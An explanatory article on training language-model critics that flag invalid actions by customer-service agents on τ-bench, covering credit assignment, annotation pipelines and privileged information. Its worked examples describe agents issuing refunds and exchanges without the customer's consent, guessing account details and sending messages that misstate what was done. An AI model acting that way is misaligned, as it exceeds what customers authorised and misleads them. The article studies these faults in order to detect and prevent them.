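# Training critics to explain why an agent's action is invalid, and using them to train the agent

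## Agents, task outcomes and critics

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling software tools, reading the results and, in many jobs, talking to a person. A critic is a second model that judges whether an action the agent proposes is valid and explains why. Developers can run the critic alongside the agent to block invalid actions, or use its written judgments to train the agent. Both uses address a weakness in the usual way of training agents, which relies on a single score from a grader after the whole task is over.

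### A return that goes wrong

Suppose an agent handles customer service for an online shop. A customer has received a kettle and a desk lamp in separate orders and wants to return the kettle. The agent asks for an email address, looks up the account and reads the contents of both orders. The customer also wants a tracking number and a change of address, so the conversation takes thirty actions. At the fourteenth, the agent proposes a refund on the lamp order. It has not asked the customer to confirm, although the shop's rules require an explicit yes before any such change. The refund goes through, and the agent handles everything else correctly in its other sixteen actions.

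Most papers write this loop in nearly the same symbols. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, a system that joins critic training to policy training, use the following. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, which is either a message from the customer or the output of a tool. The history h_t holds all the earlier observations and actions. K stands for the tools and the written rules, which stay fixed. The policy π, meaning the model that chooses the agent's actions, draws the next action a_t from a probability distribution that depends on all of these:

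π(a_t | h_t, o_t, K)

The action is a tool call or a reply to the customer, and carrying it out produces the next observation, o_{t+1}. The full sequence of observations and actions is the trajectory. Its outcome label Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected Y. (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, count the newest observation as part of h_t, which changes only the bookkeeping.)

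In the shop, a_14 is the refund call and Y is 0. By step 14 the agent has seen the customer's request and the contents of both orders, and K includes the rule about confirmation. A careful reader of this information could have caught the mistake before the refund went through.

### τ-bench and its way of grading

The shop follows the retail part of *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents that much of the work on critics relies on. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built it at Sierra, a company that makes such agents. The retail part has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A second part covers airline bookings under more complicated rules. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees, and the designers revised each script until only one final state of the database could count as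 correct. The agent gets the tools and a written policy, and may take at most 30 actions.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected one and checks that the agent's replies contained any facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. The reward is 1 only if both checks pass. These checks are fast and need no human judge, but they cover only the end state and a few strings of text. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the policy by making the right return without asking for confirmation and still score 1. If the shop's agent had picked the kettle order at step 14 and skipped the question, Y would have been 1.

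Other evidence also suggests that the retail score tests rule-following only loosely. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from the prompt of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, its success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks. They suspect that most of the retail successes came from common sense. They also read 36 failed retail conversations and attributed 55% of the failures to wrong arguments or wrong information, the category that would include the lamp refund. Another 25% came from wrong decisions under the rules, and 19% from requests that the agent only partly finished.

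A shop needs an agent that gets the same request right every time, which an average success rate does not measure. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed. If n attempts at a task give c successes, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of such choices that contain only successes. With 4 successes in 5 trials, pass^1 is 4/5, or 0.8. There are five ways to choose four of the trials and only one of them leaves out the failure, so pass^4 is 1/5, or 0.2. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, would give a perfect 1 for the same trials at k = 4.

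Two agents with the same pass^1 can differ widely in pass^4. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both its pass^1 and pass^4 are 0.5. If it instead has a 50% chance of solving each task on any trial, its pass^1 is still 0.5 but its pass^4 is about 0.06. GPT-4o was closer to the second case, with a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 below 25% on retail tasks. With five trials per task, each task's pass^4 score can only be 0, 0.2 or 1, so the average over a few dozen tasks can change by several percentage points through luck.

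*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), one of two later versions of the test, gave the simulated customer tools as well. In its telecom tasks, the agent has to talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone, and the grader checks conditions on the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Success rates fell by about 20 points when agents had to guide a customer instead of holding all the tools themselves. Barres and colleagues also checked the simulated customers for mistakes. They found errors in 40% of retail conversations and critical errors in 12%, compared with 16% and 6% in telecom. Some retail zeros are therefore probably caused by the simulated customer's mistakes, and a method that learns from Y inherits that noise.

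The third version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, appeared in March 2026. It added a banking domain in which the agent must search 698 documents for the relevant rules and the names of some tools. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of those tasks, and about 40% when given exactly the right documents. The new version also added telephone conversations with the background noise, accents and interruptions that *τ-Voice* (2026) describes. Sierra also corrected retail, airline and telecom tasks whose expected actions were wrong or ambiguous, which may matter more for training research than the additions. Scores from before and after the corrections are therefore not strictly comparable.

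### The credit assignment problem

A developer who has only the thirty-action trajectory and the label Y = 0 can't tell which action or actions were at fault. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from rewards, dividing responsibility for an outcome among the actions before it is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. If training spreads the final reward evenly, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

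The label Y does not include the advantage of each action, which is the standard measure of how an action changes the expected reward. The value V(s) of a situation s is the average reward the policy can expect from there on, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if it first takes action a. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). If the shop's agent would have finished the task 70% of the time from the moment before step 14, V is 0.7. No tool can undo the lamp refund it makes at that step, so Q is 0 and the advantage is −0.7. The correct change of address a few steps later has an advantage of 0, because the task could no longer succeed.

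The developer could measure the advantage by restoring the database and the conversation to the moment before step 14 in several copies. They would try the lamp refund in some copies and another action in the rest, run every copy to the end and compare the average outcomes. Zhang proves that this comparison is unbiased if the copies start from the same restored state and share the same later policy and grader. This method is slow, and many environments cannot be restored to an earlier state.

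Without the rewind, records of text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt. In Zhang's proof, a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action, and every recorded attempt succeeds. Those records are consistent with two possibilities, one in which the action raises the expected reward by a half and one in which it lowers it by a half. Zhang concludes that the judgements of both critics and numerical scorers are proxies for causal credit until someone checks them against real continuations.

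Critics of single actions avoid part of this difficulty because they can answer a narrower question. Whether the refund matched the customer's request and had the customer's consent depends on h_14, o_14 and K, not on later events. An action can still be invalid without harming Y, as with an unconfirmed refund on the right order. Turning final outcomes into reliable credit for single actions remains an open problem, and *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026) treats it as a central challenge.

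### Three ways to train an agent

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. Each example pairs a context with a target text, and training makes each token (a word or piece of a word) of the target more probable given the text before it. For an agent, the context is h_t, o_t and K, and the target is the action a_t. The examples may come from people or from a stronger model. The method treats every target as correct, so if the unconfirmed refund is among the examples, the model learns to make unconfirmed refunds.

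In rejection fine-tuning, the developer runs the policy several times on each training task, discards the attempts with Y = 0 and fine-tunes it on the rest. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), Yuan and colleagues applied the method to mathematics, where different correct routes to the same answer gave the model more varied examples. Mathematics suits the method because, as *Self-Explore* (2024) notes, a correct numerical answer is strong evidence that the reasoning was sound. Success on a retail task is weaker evidence that the steps leading to it were sound. The filter also discards the whole failed conversation, including the twenty-nine good actions around the lamp refund.

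Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, makes use of failures as well. Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, each attempt i gets a reward r_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, with limits on how far the policy can move. With four successes and one failure, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets +0.5 and the failure gets −2. In the basic version, every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so the lamp refund and the accurate reply about the tracking number both get −2. Good actions also appear in successful attempts, so some of this error should cancel out over many groups, but this takes many samples. *VICT* (2026) attributes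 the inefficiency of training on long agent tasks to this uniform signal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) also points out that if all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

### Value functions and critics that write

In reinforcement learning, "critic" has traditionally meant a value function, a network that estimates V, the expected final reward, as a number. PPO, the method that Shao and colleagues adapted to make GRPO, trains a value function alongside the policy and uses it to judge whether a result was better or worse than expected. Shao and colleagues replaced the value function with the group average because it is usually about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of compute, and because it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. Papers that describe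 GRPO as having no critic mean that it has no value function.

The critics that judge agents' actions are language models that output text. At step 14, a good value function's estimate would drop from about 0.7 to near 0 once the lamp refund went through. The agent could tell from the drop where the error occurred, but not whether to pick the other order, ask for confirmation or do something else. Process reward models, which give each step a numerical score, also locate errors without explaining them. A critic, by contrast, could write that the customer asked to return the kettle, that this order contains the lamp, and that the customer has not yet agreed to a refund. But a critic can give a false reason for a correct verdict, and checking the verdict against a label would not catch this.

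### History: language feedback from 2017 to 2023

The idea of steering an agent with critiques in ordinary language predates current language models. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017) built what they called a language-based critique policy for Frogger, an arcade game about a frog crossing a busy road. They wanted people to think aloud as they played, saying for example that they were dodging an obstacle coming up beside them, but in the experiments simulated players supplied both the moves and the descriptions. A translation network learned to connect these descriptions with the position on the board and the move. On a new map, the network gave a probability for each possible move, and the algorithm multiplied these by the probabilities from the learner's own experience. The weight on the advice shrank over time so that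 bad advice would lose influence. The method beat both an ordinary learning algorithm and a version that learned only from demonstrations. The network only read language and did not write critiques.

By 2022 language models could write feedback, and several groups used them to do so. Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) observe in *REFINER* that much of this research needed large amounts of human feedback. Welleck and colleagues trained a second model, the corrector, to learn what mistakes a first model makes and how to repair them. In 2023 Self-Refine and Reflexion had models revise their work in response to written critiques. Saeidi and colleagues object that both methods come too late for an agent with tools, since Self-Refine needs a finished output and Reflexion needs a final reward, and by then an invalid action such as a refund may already have gone through.

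REFINER, by Paul and colleagues, is the clearest early case of a trained critic that comments on intermediate steps. They created its training data without human critics, by introducing errors into correct work. For a mathematical word problem, they changed a number or an operator in the right equation and used a description of the change as the critic's target output, for example a sentence stating that the operator in the first equation is incorrect. The critic learned to produce such sentences from the problem and the altered equation, and a second model, the generator, learned to revise its equations in response to feedback. During the generator's training, this feedback came from an oracle with access to the correct answer, and the trained critic replaced the oracle only at test time. The method requires a correct version of each step and a short list of ways to introduce errors into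 it, and a long customer-service conversation usually has neither.

Paul and colleagues preferred feedback in words to a single score because nobody had a good way to express different kinds of reasoning error as one number, and because the usual scoring functions compared an answer with a reference solution, which is not available in real use. On SVAMP, a set of word problems, their smaller generator wrote the correct equation 34.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 31.5% after PPO and 47.2% with REFINER. For a larger generator the figures were 46.7%, 48.2% and 53.8%. The comparison somewhat favours REFINER, because its models also had the critic's help during the test. More direct evidence about the critic comes from GPT-3.5, which received no further training. The critic's comments raised its share of correct equations from 64.1% to 67.3%, and of correct answers from 67.1% to 70.6%.

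## What makes a proposed action invalid

An action is invalid if the agent lacked adequate grounds for it when it proposed it. Under Saeidi and colleagues' tests, an action fails if it relies on invented information, breaks a rule of the domain or uses the wrong tool. Whoever applies the tests may consider only what the agent could have seen when it proposed the action.

### The three tests

Let c_t stand for (h_t, o_t, a_t, K), meaning the history, the newest observation, the proposed action, and the fixed rules and tools. The functions f_hall, f_domain and f_tool each return true if they find a fault of their own kind. The label of the action is

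y_t = 1[¬f_hall(c_t) ∧ ¬f_domain(c_t) ∧ ¬f_tool(c_t)]

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One fault is enough to make the action invalid. The next observation, o_{t+1}, is not part of c_t, so the result of an action has no bearing on its label.

Hallucination, which f_hall tests for, covers fabricated information, unsupported assumptions and tool arguments that conflict with what the agent has observed. Domain violations include skipping a required confirmation or exchanging an order whose status does not allow it. Wrong tool use includes cancelling an order when the customer wants to return it. Saeidi and colleagues use a separate language model for each test and limit what it checks. The tool checker does not check for rule violations, and the hallucination checker examines only the tool's arguments, not the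 choice of tool. An invented price in a message to the customer counts as a domain violation because a message has no tool arguments.

The lamp refund fails the domain test because the customer never said yes. It passes the tool test because the customer wants to return something and the agent chose the tool for returns. The hallucination test is harder to apply. Under the paper's definition, the lamp order is a hallucinated argument because it conflicts with a request about the kettle. The checker's instructions are narrower and only require each value to appear word for word in the conversation, the tool outputs, the rules or the tool descriptions. The lamp order's number does appear there, because the agent had just read both orders. If the customer had carelessly agreed to "the refund", a literal reading of the checks could have let the wrong order through.

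Saeidi and colleagues report a similar failure. A customer wanted to change a grill in a pending order to match one from an earlier delivery, and the agent swapped the two item numbers in its call. Their trained critic approved the call on the grounds that the arguments were accurate and came from the conversation. Both numbers did come from the conversation, but because they were swapped, the shop's system returned an error and the task failed.

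### Four properties that are easy to confuse with validity

A program can check whether an action is executable, but the result is weak evidence of whether the action is valid. The lamp refund is invalid, yet it runs without an error. An agent may also look up a customer by the email address the customer has just typed and get back "user not found", even though the lookup was valid.

Validity also differs from efficiency. In one successful run from Saeidi and colleagues, the agent fetched the same list of cameras three times while the customer kept asking for a longer zoom. The repeats were wasteful but broke no rule. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, scored the two properties separately on τ-bench. Mistral-Large-3 finished its conversations fastest but complied with the shop's policy in only 50% of retail attempts, while GPT-5 took about four times as long and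 complied in 91%. However, Saeidi and colleagues' tool checker also flags a lookup by email when one by name and postcode would better suit the available information, which is close to penalizing inefficiency.

A valid action also does not have to raise the chance of success. For example, a permitted change to an order can have a negative advantage if it blocks another change that the customer wants. An invalid action, such as an unconfirmed refund on the right order, may even have a slightly positive advantage, because skipping the confirmation saves the agent one of its thirty actions.

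A trajectory's outcome doesn't reliably show which of its actions were valid. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of 1,000 agent trajectories, a quarter of them from τ²-Bench. In the τ²-Bench conversations, 8% of the steps in successful trajectories were wrong, and 47% of the steps in failed ones were right. Rejection fine-tuning, which keeps only successful trajectories, would train on those wrong steps and discard the right ones.

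Stricter definitions of a violation give much larger figures. Cao and colleagues found that between 27% and 78% of the successes that τ-bench credits to three models contained at least one violation. When they counted only successes without violations, GPT-5's retail success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%. GPT-5 was also the judge, but the researchers read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed about 94% of them. Their count includes misquoted policies and unanswered questions as well as forbidden actions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 conversations with a perfect τ²-Bench reward. The most common violation across all of the agent's conversations was sending text and a tool call in the same message, which the protocol forbids but few customers would mind. The share of successes that contain an invalid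 action therefore depends heavily on which rules K includes.

### Usefulness as an alternative standard

*The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI), in which a critic assesses each candidate action on three dimensions. Contribution is how far the action helps to complete the task, feasibility is whether it is on the list of actions the agent may take, and efficiency is whether it avoids unnecessary steps. The critic then gives an overall grade on a five-step scale from "Excellent" to "Very Poor".

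If the shop's agent refunds the kettle, the right item, without asking the customer, the action would probably earn a high grade from CGI, because it contributes directly to the task, uses a tool on the list and saves a turn. The same action would fail Saeidi and colleagues' tests. The difference makes sense because Yang and colleagues tested CGI in a simulated web shop, a science game and a Minecraft crafting game, where no customer has to consent and an agent can usually recover from a poor move.

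A grade also allows for small faults. In a training example from Yang and colleagues, an agent searching for a T-shirt typed "XXL" instead of "xx-large" and "under 50" instead of "< 50.00". The critique rated the search "Good" and suggested the exact wording. If the customer had written only "xx-large", the requirement that values appear word for word would make "XXL" a hallucination and invalidate the whole action.

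A third approach is to compare the agent's actions with a reference solution. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) labels a step correct if its tool calls match the reference calls in number, order, choice of tool and arguments, so any extra call is an error. This check is easy to run and leaves little room for dispute, but it measures agreement with one solution, which the agent never sees.

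### Hard cases

Saeidi and colleagues count a guessed order number as a hallucination even if it happens to be right, in which case the call matches the reference and the task may well succeed. Their checker must trace every argument to a source and must not accept typical defaults or obvious values. This seems right for a shop, where an agent that guesses order numbers would eventually refund a stranger's order. Their examples also include wrong guesses. Before a customer had given any name, the agent tried to find the account of a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The untrained model made this lookup at the start of a run that failed, and the trained policy made the same lookup at the start of a run that succeeded. The lookup was invalid in both runs, though it did no damage because a failed lookup changes nothing in the database.

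A lookup that finds nothing can be valid. If the customer supplies an email address and the shop has no account under it, the agent used a suitable tool with an argument from the customer, and it could not have known that the lookup would fail. Fan and colleagues would probably label this step neutral, their category for reasonable steps that bring little progress, which includes failures outside the agent's control. Reference matching counts the step as an error if the reference solution searches by name and postcode without trying the email first. Fan and colleagues do, however, mark a repeated failed action as wrong unless the agent changes its strategy.

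An action can also match the reference but come before the customer has revealed the need for it. The annotating models in Saeidi and colleagues' system can see the customer's full plan, but they are instructed not to treat its details as things the customer has already said. In one of the printed conversations, a customer asked to exchange a camera for the one with the longest zoom. The untrained agent found the right camera and immediately made the exchange, charging the difference to a credit card. The customer mentioned PayPal only afterwards, and the system refused to change the payment method. If the customer's plan had named that credit card, the call would have matched the reference in every argument, but it would still have been invalid because the agent had not asked how the customer wanted to pay or received the customer's confirmation.

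The last case is a message in which the agent honestly reports an earlier violation, such as telling the customer that it has refunded the lamp order. Saeidi and colleagues assign the fault to the refund alone, and flag the message only if it adds a new violation, such as an invented fact. Fan and colleagues also count later steps that depend on a wrong step as wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. By that rule, the honest report could also be wrong unless the agent acknowledges the mistake and starts to repair it. Saeidi and colleagues' rule looks safer for training an agent, since a critic that flags honest reports could teach the agent not to make them.

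Real messages are often harder to classify. After the premature camera exchange, the agent wrote that it had processed the request, then asked the customer to confirm that it should proceed. The exchange had already been processed, so the question wrongly implied that the customer could still decline. A later message promised faster delivery, although the agent had done nothing to arrange it. A strict checker could flag both messages as further mistakes, separate from the premature exchange.

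### Why judge single actions at all

The argument for a critic of single actions needs three things to be true, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Failures must trace to identifiable actions. The failure in the camera conversation clearly does, since the exchange call locked in the wrong payment method and nothing the agent tried later could undo it. Fan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their data as a whole. Annotators marked 48% of the steps in failed τ²-Bench conversations as wrong, which the researchers interpret as a build-up of local mistakes rather than the effect of one bad action. But under their error-propagation rule, one bad refund can produce a string of wrong labels, so the percentage doesn't show whether there were many separate mistakes or one mistake with consequences.

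A reader must also be able to recognise the bad action before it runs. Fan and colleagues asked 20 models to label every step, and checked whether the first step each model marked as an error was the same as the annotators'. On τ²-Bench, the best models were correct on 65.6% of trajectories, even though flagging nothing counted as correct when a trajectory had no errors. These models also read the whole conversation, whereas a critic that works before execution sees only the part up to step t. Stronger models have appeared since, but the result suggests that the task is hard even with hindsight. The annotators agreed with one another 89% of the time, with the help of official solutions and other models' annotations.

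Saeidi and colleagues write that the right label is often undecidable from c_t alone, so they show their annotating models privileged information. This seems to conflict with their definition, under which an action is valid if nobody could tell from c_t that it was wrong. The charitable reading is that the extra information helps the annotating model notice a fault that a very careful reader of c_t could have found.

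Finally, stopping the action must save the task. Saeidi and colleagues show this in another run of the camera task. The customer asked for more than the 10x zoom available, and the agent proposed to exchange the camera for the 10x model anyway and charge a credit card. After the critic rejected the call, the agent explained that 10x was the maximum and asked whether to go ahead, and the customer agreed and chose PayPal. This is a good illustration, but the researchers selected it. Rejecting an action helps only if the agent has a better one to propose, and it doesn't improve Y if the rejected action was harmless, like the search for John Doe. Rejecting a valid action adds delay and may push the agent towards a worse one.

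### Exploration and later consequences

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, object to classifying single steps as correct or faulty. They argue that an action which looks unproductive may be necessary to explore the environment or gather information, so the distinction may not be meaningful. Labels on single steps are also costly. Their method, Caddie, instead trains a critic by whether its advice helps an agent succeed.

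Searches are a serious problem for any definition of invalidity based on progress, because a search's value often becomes clear only when the agent uses or ignores what it found. Yang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by telling their critic to count reasonable exploration as a contribution, but the critic must still decide what is reasonable. Saeidi and colleagues' hallucination and domain tests are much less affected, because reading an order that turns out to be irrelevant neither invents information nor breaks a rule. Their tool test is more affected, because it requires judging what the current step needs.

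Fan and colleagues introduced the neutral label so that agents would not lose credit for necessary trial and error. Neutral steps made up about 10% of the steps in failed attempts at GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions, but under 5% in τ²-Bench conversations, whether failed or successful. The researchers analysed two models' mistakes in detail. Both models judged neutral steps less accurately than right or wrong ones, and their most common error on neutral steps was to label them right. These results suggest that the objection is strongest for agents that search the web or an unfamiliar environment, and weaker for customer service, where written rules often determine whether a step is right.

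Saeidi and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, which does affect customer service. Their critic checks the current action but does not explicitly model its consequences. Polezhaev and colleagues describe a retail task that shows why this matters. A customer confirmed two changes to a pending order, a different watch and a new delivery address. One agent changed the watch first, which locked the address, and a human had to take over. Another agent changed the address first and completed both requests. Each change used the right tool, with correct arguments and the customer's consent, but the first agent started with the wrong one.

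Whether the three tests can catch this depends on K. If the shop's rules mention the lock, a careful critic could work out from the information at step t that the watch should wait, and might treat the wrong order as a domain violation. If they don't, the first agent's action was valid but unlucky. The definition is meant to hold an agent responsible only for what it could have known. A developer who wants the critic to anticipate consequences needs a different label, such as an estimate of future success.

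### The parts of a critique

A critique can have three parts: a yes-or-no verdict on whether the action is valid, a rationale for that verdict, and a correction suggesting what the agent should do instead. In the camera run, the critic judged the action invalid because the customer had asked for something beyond 10x and had not agreed to the exchange. It suggested that the agent explain the situation and ask for confirmation.

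Researchers combine these parts in different ways. Saeidi and colleagues' critic writes its rationale, including any correction, before its verdict. Yang and colleagues split the critique into discrimination, which analyses the action on their three dimensions, and revision, which contains the grade and a suggested replacement. Polezhaev and colleagues ask for an analysis of the situation and advice on the next steps, with no verdict. They regard a critique as an intervention that should improve the outcome, not as a judgement of whether a step was correct.

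The choice matters because the parts have different uses and can fail separately. A program can block an action using only the verdict, while a correction may itself be an invalid action. In another of Polezhaev and colleagues' retail examples, a customer wanted a damaged bicycle refunded to the Mastercard used to buy it. A prompted critic advised a refund to the customer's Visa card. The agent followed the advice, the system rejected the return, and the conversation went to a human.

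Critiques and reflections also differ in timing. A critique made before execution uses only c_t. If Saeidi and colleagues' critic rejects an action, the database stays unchanged, the agent revises the action, and the rejected proposal never enters the trajectory. Yang and colleagues' critic comments on five candidate actions before the agent chooses one. A Reflexion-style reflection can use every later observation and the outcome Y, which makes the diagnosis easier, but it helps only the next attempt.

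Caddie's critic falls between the two. It comments during the attempt, usually when the agent asks for help, but it responds to the situation so far rather than to a proposed action. Its advice can steer the agent away from the lamp refund at step 14. If the agent proposes the refund anyway, no critic checks the call before it runs.

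## Turning a task's outcome into judgements of single actions

A critic learns from examples of actions, each with a verdict and a rationale, and people are slow to write these. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the errors in 39 failed τ-bench retail conversations, taking about 20 minutes on each. At that speed, the 2,500 conversations behind CAST's critic would have taken more than 800 hours. Saeidi and colleagues used a team of language models instead of human annotators. They gave some of these models the reference plan for each task, which contains the customer's full instructions and the tool calls the task requires.

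### From 500 tasks to 2,500 annotated conversations

Saeidi and colleagues ran each of the 500 tasks in τ-bench's retail training set five times, with enough randomness in the agent's choices to make the conversations differ, and kept both successes and failures. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, played the agent, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B played the customer. Qwen3-32B solves only about a third of the benchmark's retail test tasks, so most of the training conversations probably failed.

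In the second stage, six model agents annotate every action. A rule extractor and a tool extractor prepare the material, three checkers each look for one kind of fault, and a final judge writes the rationale and the verdict. Saeidi and colleagues tried two versions of Qwen3.5 as annotators and preferred the larger, 122-billion-parameter version, though they give no figures for the quality of its annotations. The process takes a lot of computing. If each conversation has 15 agent actions, six calls per action come to 225,000 calls for the whole set.

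### The lamp refund goes through the checkers

At step 14 of the shop conversation, the agent has just read the customer's orders and proposes the unconfirmed refund on the lamp.

The rule extractor receives the shop's rules and the newest observation, here the contents of an order, and picks out the rules that matter for the next step. The tool extractor uses the same observation to shortlist suitable tools. Neither model receives the earlier messages or the proposed refund, which show that the customer wants to return something, so the rule extractor may leave out the rule about confirmation. The checkers can still apply that rule because they also receive the complete rules.

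The domain checker reads the conversation, the proposed call and the plan. It finds no message in which the customer agrees to a refund, and it must quote the broken rule word for word. It treats the agent's statements as unverified unless a customer message or a tool output supports them, so the agent could not have passed this check by writing earlier that the customer had confirmed.

The tool checker assumes that the agent has broken no rule, and the hallucination checker assumes that the tool is right. Neither flags the action, because the tool is suitable for a return and the lamp order's number appears in a tool output.

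The final judge may approve an action only if all three checks passed, so its verdict is No. Its rationale would be that the shop needs an explicit yes before a refund, and that the agent should have described the refund and asked for that yes.

The verdict is right, but no checker was assigned to catch the wrong order. The plan identifies the kettle's order, but the hallucination checker, which examines the arguments, isn't given the plan. The tool checker is given the plan but is told to ignore the arguments, and the domain checker looks for broken rules. A capable model might mention the lamp anyway, but this gap could help explain why the trained critic later approved the call with the two swapped grill numbers.

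### Training the critic

Saeidi and colleagues turn the annotated conversations into training examples that have the tools and rules at the top and leave out the plan. For every action, the critic learns to write the rationale e_t, then a fixed question about whether the action is correct, then Yes or No. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in this way for three passes through the data, minimising

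L = λ_exp L_exp + λ_ver L_ver

where L_exp is the loss on the rationale, L_ver is the loss on the verdict, and the two λs set their relative weight. The paper does not write out the two losses. The usual choice for a language model is the negative log-probability of the target text, which would give

L_exp = −Σ_j log p(e_{t,j} | c_t, e_{t,<j})

L_ver = −log p(y_t | c_t, e_t)

where c_t is the context of the action, as before, and e_{t,j} is the j-th token of the rationale. Separate weights help because the two texts differ so much in length. One rationale printed in the paper has about 200 words, and the verdict after it has one. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, so the verdict would supply less than 1% of the terms in the loss.

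L_ver probably does less than it appears to, however. During training, the verdict follows the annotators' rationale, and No is easy to predict once that text has said that the customer never agreed. In use, the critic writes its own rationale before the verdict. It therefore does most of the judging when it begins to write an objection or an approval, and L_exp trains that part.

### The plan and the outcome label

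Saeidi and colleagues describe CAST as a framework that "converts sparse task outcomes into action-level supervision". A reader could take this to mean that the verdicts on single actions come from the outcome label Y. They don't. The annotation function is

V(h_t, o_t, a_t, K, Ω) → (e_t, y_t)

where Ω stands for the privileged information, in this case the plan. Y is not an input. The prompts in the paper's appendix match the formula: the domain checker, the tool checker and the final judge receive the plan, and no annotator learns whether the conversation succeeded. If somebody reversed all 2,500 outcome labels, the critic's training data would stay exactly the same.

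The researchers use Y in a later round, in which the trained critic checks the same agent's actions in new conversations on the 500 tasks. They train the policy only on the conversations with Y = 1. The critic itself learned from verdicts that a much larger model reached by applying the written rules and the plan.

This matters to anyone who wants to copy the method. The plan and Y both derive from the reference actions, which the benchmark's grader uses to check the final database, but Y is a single bit while the plan is close to an answer key. A real shop may know which of its old conversations ended well, but it probably doesn't have the correct tool calls for each one. It could still run the annotators, since Saeidi and colleagues treat Ω as optional, but they did not test how good the annotations would be without it.

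### What privileged information is worth

Zeng and colleagues did run such a test for CAFT, a related method that trains an agent on critiques of its own mistakes. Their annotator, Gemma 4 31B, gets more help than CAST's. It receives the reference actions, the reward criteria, the customer's hidden script and sometimes part of the database. Its detailed prompt also describes typical errors, such as acting on the wrong order or skipping a required confirmation.

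To separate the two kinds of help, the researchers had the same model annotate the same conversations under four conditions. They then trained three small agents on each set of annotations and measured their success on held-out airline and retail tasks, in per cent:

| Help for the annotator | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged information and detailed prompt | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
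| Privileged information only | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| Detailed prompt only | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| Neither | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 |
| Agent before any training | 24.5 | 42.4 | 47.8 |

Removing only the privileged information lowered scores by 7.5 points on average, while removing only the detailed prompt lowered them by 2.7. The effect of privileged information ranged from 12.4 points for the weakest agent to 2.6 for the strongest. Nemotron gained 9.4 points from annotations made with neither, compared with 12.5 from annotations made with both, so a developer without reference plans could still benefit from this approach.

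The experiment measured the trained agents' success, not the accuracy of the annotations, so it doesn't show which verdicts changed. It also removed the reference actions, the reward criteria and the script all at once, and any one of them might account for most of the loss.

CAST's hallucination checker is instructed to treat an argument as invented when in doubt, while Zeng and colleagues' annotator is told to let doubtful actions pass and mark only the few errors that affect the outcome. Their annotator would probably miss the guessed lookup of "John Doe", which CAST's checker should flag. Zeng and colleagues also made the annotator state whether each action was critical to the reward, because it otherwise marked too many steps as wrong. They trained only on the critical actions.

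CAFT and CAST also differ in when they write critiques, which limits what CAFT's result can prove about CAST. CAFT's agents write critiques only during training, so even if a critique relies on a fact from the hidden script, the agent never has to produce a similar one while serving a customer. CAST's critic has to write critiques in use, from only the conversation, the rules and the tools.

### Verdicts that the critic's inputs may not settle

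In the earlier example, changing the watch in an order locks the order's delivery address. This time, the rules don't mention the lock. The customer has confirmed the new watch and mentioned nothing else, but the plan includes an address change that will come up two messages later. An annotator who knows the plan may call the watch change invalid because it would block the later address change. In another conversation with the same text so far, the same action is judged valid because the plan has no address change.

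The critic is trained on identical inputs with different labels. If the label is No in 30 out of 100 such cases, the average of L_ver is lowest when the critic gives No a probability of 0.3. It will then usually answer Yes, which is correct by CAST's definition, so the conflicting labels only make its verdicts noisier. The rationales could do more harm. In those 30 cases, the reason given against the watch change may be an address that the customer has never mentioned. Training on such rationales teaches the critic to invent facts about customers.

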